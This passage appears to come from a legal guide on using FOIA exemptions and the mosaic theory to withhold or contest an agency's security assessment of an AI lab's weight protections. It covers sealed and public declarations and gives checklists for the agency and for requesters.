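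Exemption 1 is the most natural exemption for a mosaic claim, because section 1.7(e) of the current executive order expressly covers compilations. An office that failed to classify its report can still do so after receiving a request, but only document by document and with the personal involvement or direction of the agency's leadership. This discourages officials from deciding that a report is secret only after someone requests it, and a judge may well ask why they didn't classify it sooner.

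Exemption 3 works well for nuclear plants because Congress has told the NRC to protect a category called Safeguards Information. The nearest equivalent for a lab is a 2002 law that protects information about critical infrastructure when companies voluntarily give it to the Department of Homeland Security. The law would help only if D's systems qualified as critical infrastructure and D voluntarily gave the information to the department.

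Exemption 4 probably protects the largest number of pages. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, business information has generally counted as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government with an assurance of privacy. D's network diagrams should easily meet this test. "D did not meet SL3" is harder to protect because the office reached that conclusion itself. The office could argue that this sentence reveals what D's records contain, but that argument might work for a detailed finding and would hardly work for a bare result. The exemption does not concern attackers, so an office that relies on it should not present it as a mosaic claim.

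Exemption 7(E) covers only records compiled for law enforcement purposes, and an office that checks labs against a voluntary standard is not obviously enforcing any law. In a 2014 case about two dams on the Mexican border, the D.C. Circuit read this requirement fairly broadly, accepting that preventing attacks can be a law enforcement purpose. Moss was stricter in *Shapiro*, finding that the FBI had compiled its search slips to answer FOIA requests, whatever the purpose of the underlying files. The office's reports would fit 7(E) much better if Congress made weight security compulsory and gave the office power to investigate breaches.

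No exemption covers a page that shows only that the office was slow to warn D, so that page has to be released, except for any details that would help a thief.

### Writing the declaration

Agencies have often reduced the mosaic argument to a code. *Agee v. Central Intelligence Agency*, a 1981 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes an index in which the CIA marked each document with one or more letters. The letter B stood for circumstantial information that could identify a source "in combination with other information". Codes let an agency sort thousands of pages quickly, but a requester who sees only a B can't tell what the other information is or whether it exists.

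A better declaration explains the combination, the adversary, the added harm and the reason why the office can't release more of the page. The trouble is that an honest explanation may leak. Suppose the office writes that page 12 would show which of D's sites is less well protected. It has just announced that one of them is. The office should therefore write two versions, and the public one might read:

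> Page 12 contains an assessor's conclusion about a group of protections. Combined with documents already public, that conclusion would help a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service choose where to attack. A sealed declaration lists those documents and explains how much page 12 would add to them.

This would be true of good and bad results alike, since both help a thief choose a target. If the office uses the same text for every lab, readers can't infer anything from the wording. The office should also record the text in its release log before filing it, because a court filing is a public statement like any other.

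The sealed version can be specific. It would name the public documents and set out each step of the inference. It would also describe the adversary's likely resources, such as those of the criminal syndicate that SL3 is meant to stop, and what such a group would already know. To show the added harm, it could compare the results of the test readers who had page 12 with those of the group who didn't. It would then go through the page sentence by sentence. The dates of the visit, the definition of SL3 and the assessors' access can be released, but the sentence about the site can't, and the two sentences after it make sense only with it.

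The newspaper's lawyers won't see any of this evidence, which is unfair to them and leaves the judge without anybody to challenge it. The office can reduce the problem by describing its test method in the public version. The lawyers can then ask whether there was a control group, who chose the questions, and whether the readers had the same documents a thief would have.

### A checklist for each side

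For the office that is defending a refusal:

1. Before the first request arrives, decide which findings to classify, and record the damage that disclosure would do.
2. Name every exemption at the start of the case. An appeals court will usually refuse to consider one that the trial judge never heard about.
3. Complete the private note on the inference that each withheld passage would allow. If nobody can, release the passage.
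4. Separate the records that add something to the mosaic from those that merely surround a secret.
5. Check every redaction against earlier releases, testimony and answers to other requesters, and explain any difference before the other side finds it.
6. Hide the same term everywhere or nowhere.
7. Offer the judge a sealed declaration and the pages themselves.
8. When D passes its retest, review the redactions again without waiting for a ruling.

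For the requester who is contesting one:

1. Appeal within the agency first. The law normally requires it before a lawsuit, and in *Shapiro* an appeal twice led officials to send a request back for another search.
2. Ask separately for the parts that are hardest to withhold, such as the scope, the criteria, the dates, the assessors' access and any faults that the lab has already repaired.
3. Look for an official statement that is as specific as the withheld information and matches it. After *Abbotts*, press reports and outside estimates won't do.
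4. Ask what each withheld record would add. If the answer is only that its absence would be noticeable, cite the 2016 ruling in *Shapiro*.
5. Compare the redacted pages with everything else the agency has released, but think about what the comparison proves before filing it. It may prove the agency's point, and a court filing that identifies a lab's open weakness would also help a thief.
6. Ask whether the system, site or fault still exists.
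7. If the declarations are vague or contradict each other, ask the judge to read the pages in private or to hear witnesses.
8. Keep the date of the expected repair in the diary, and send a new request the day after.
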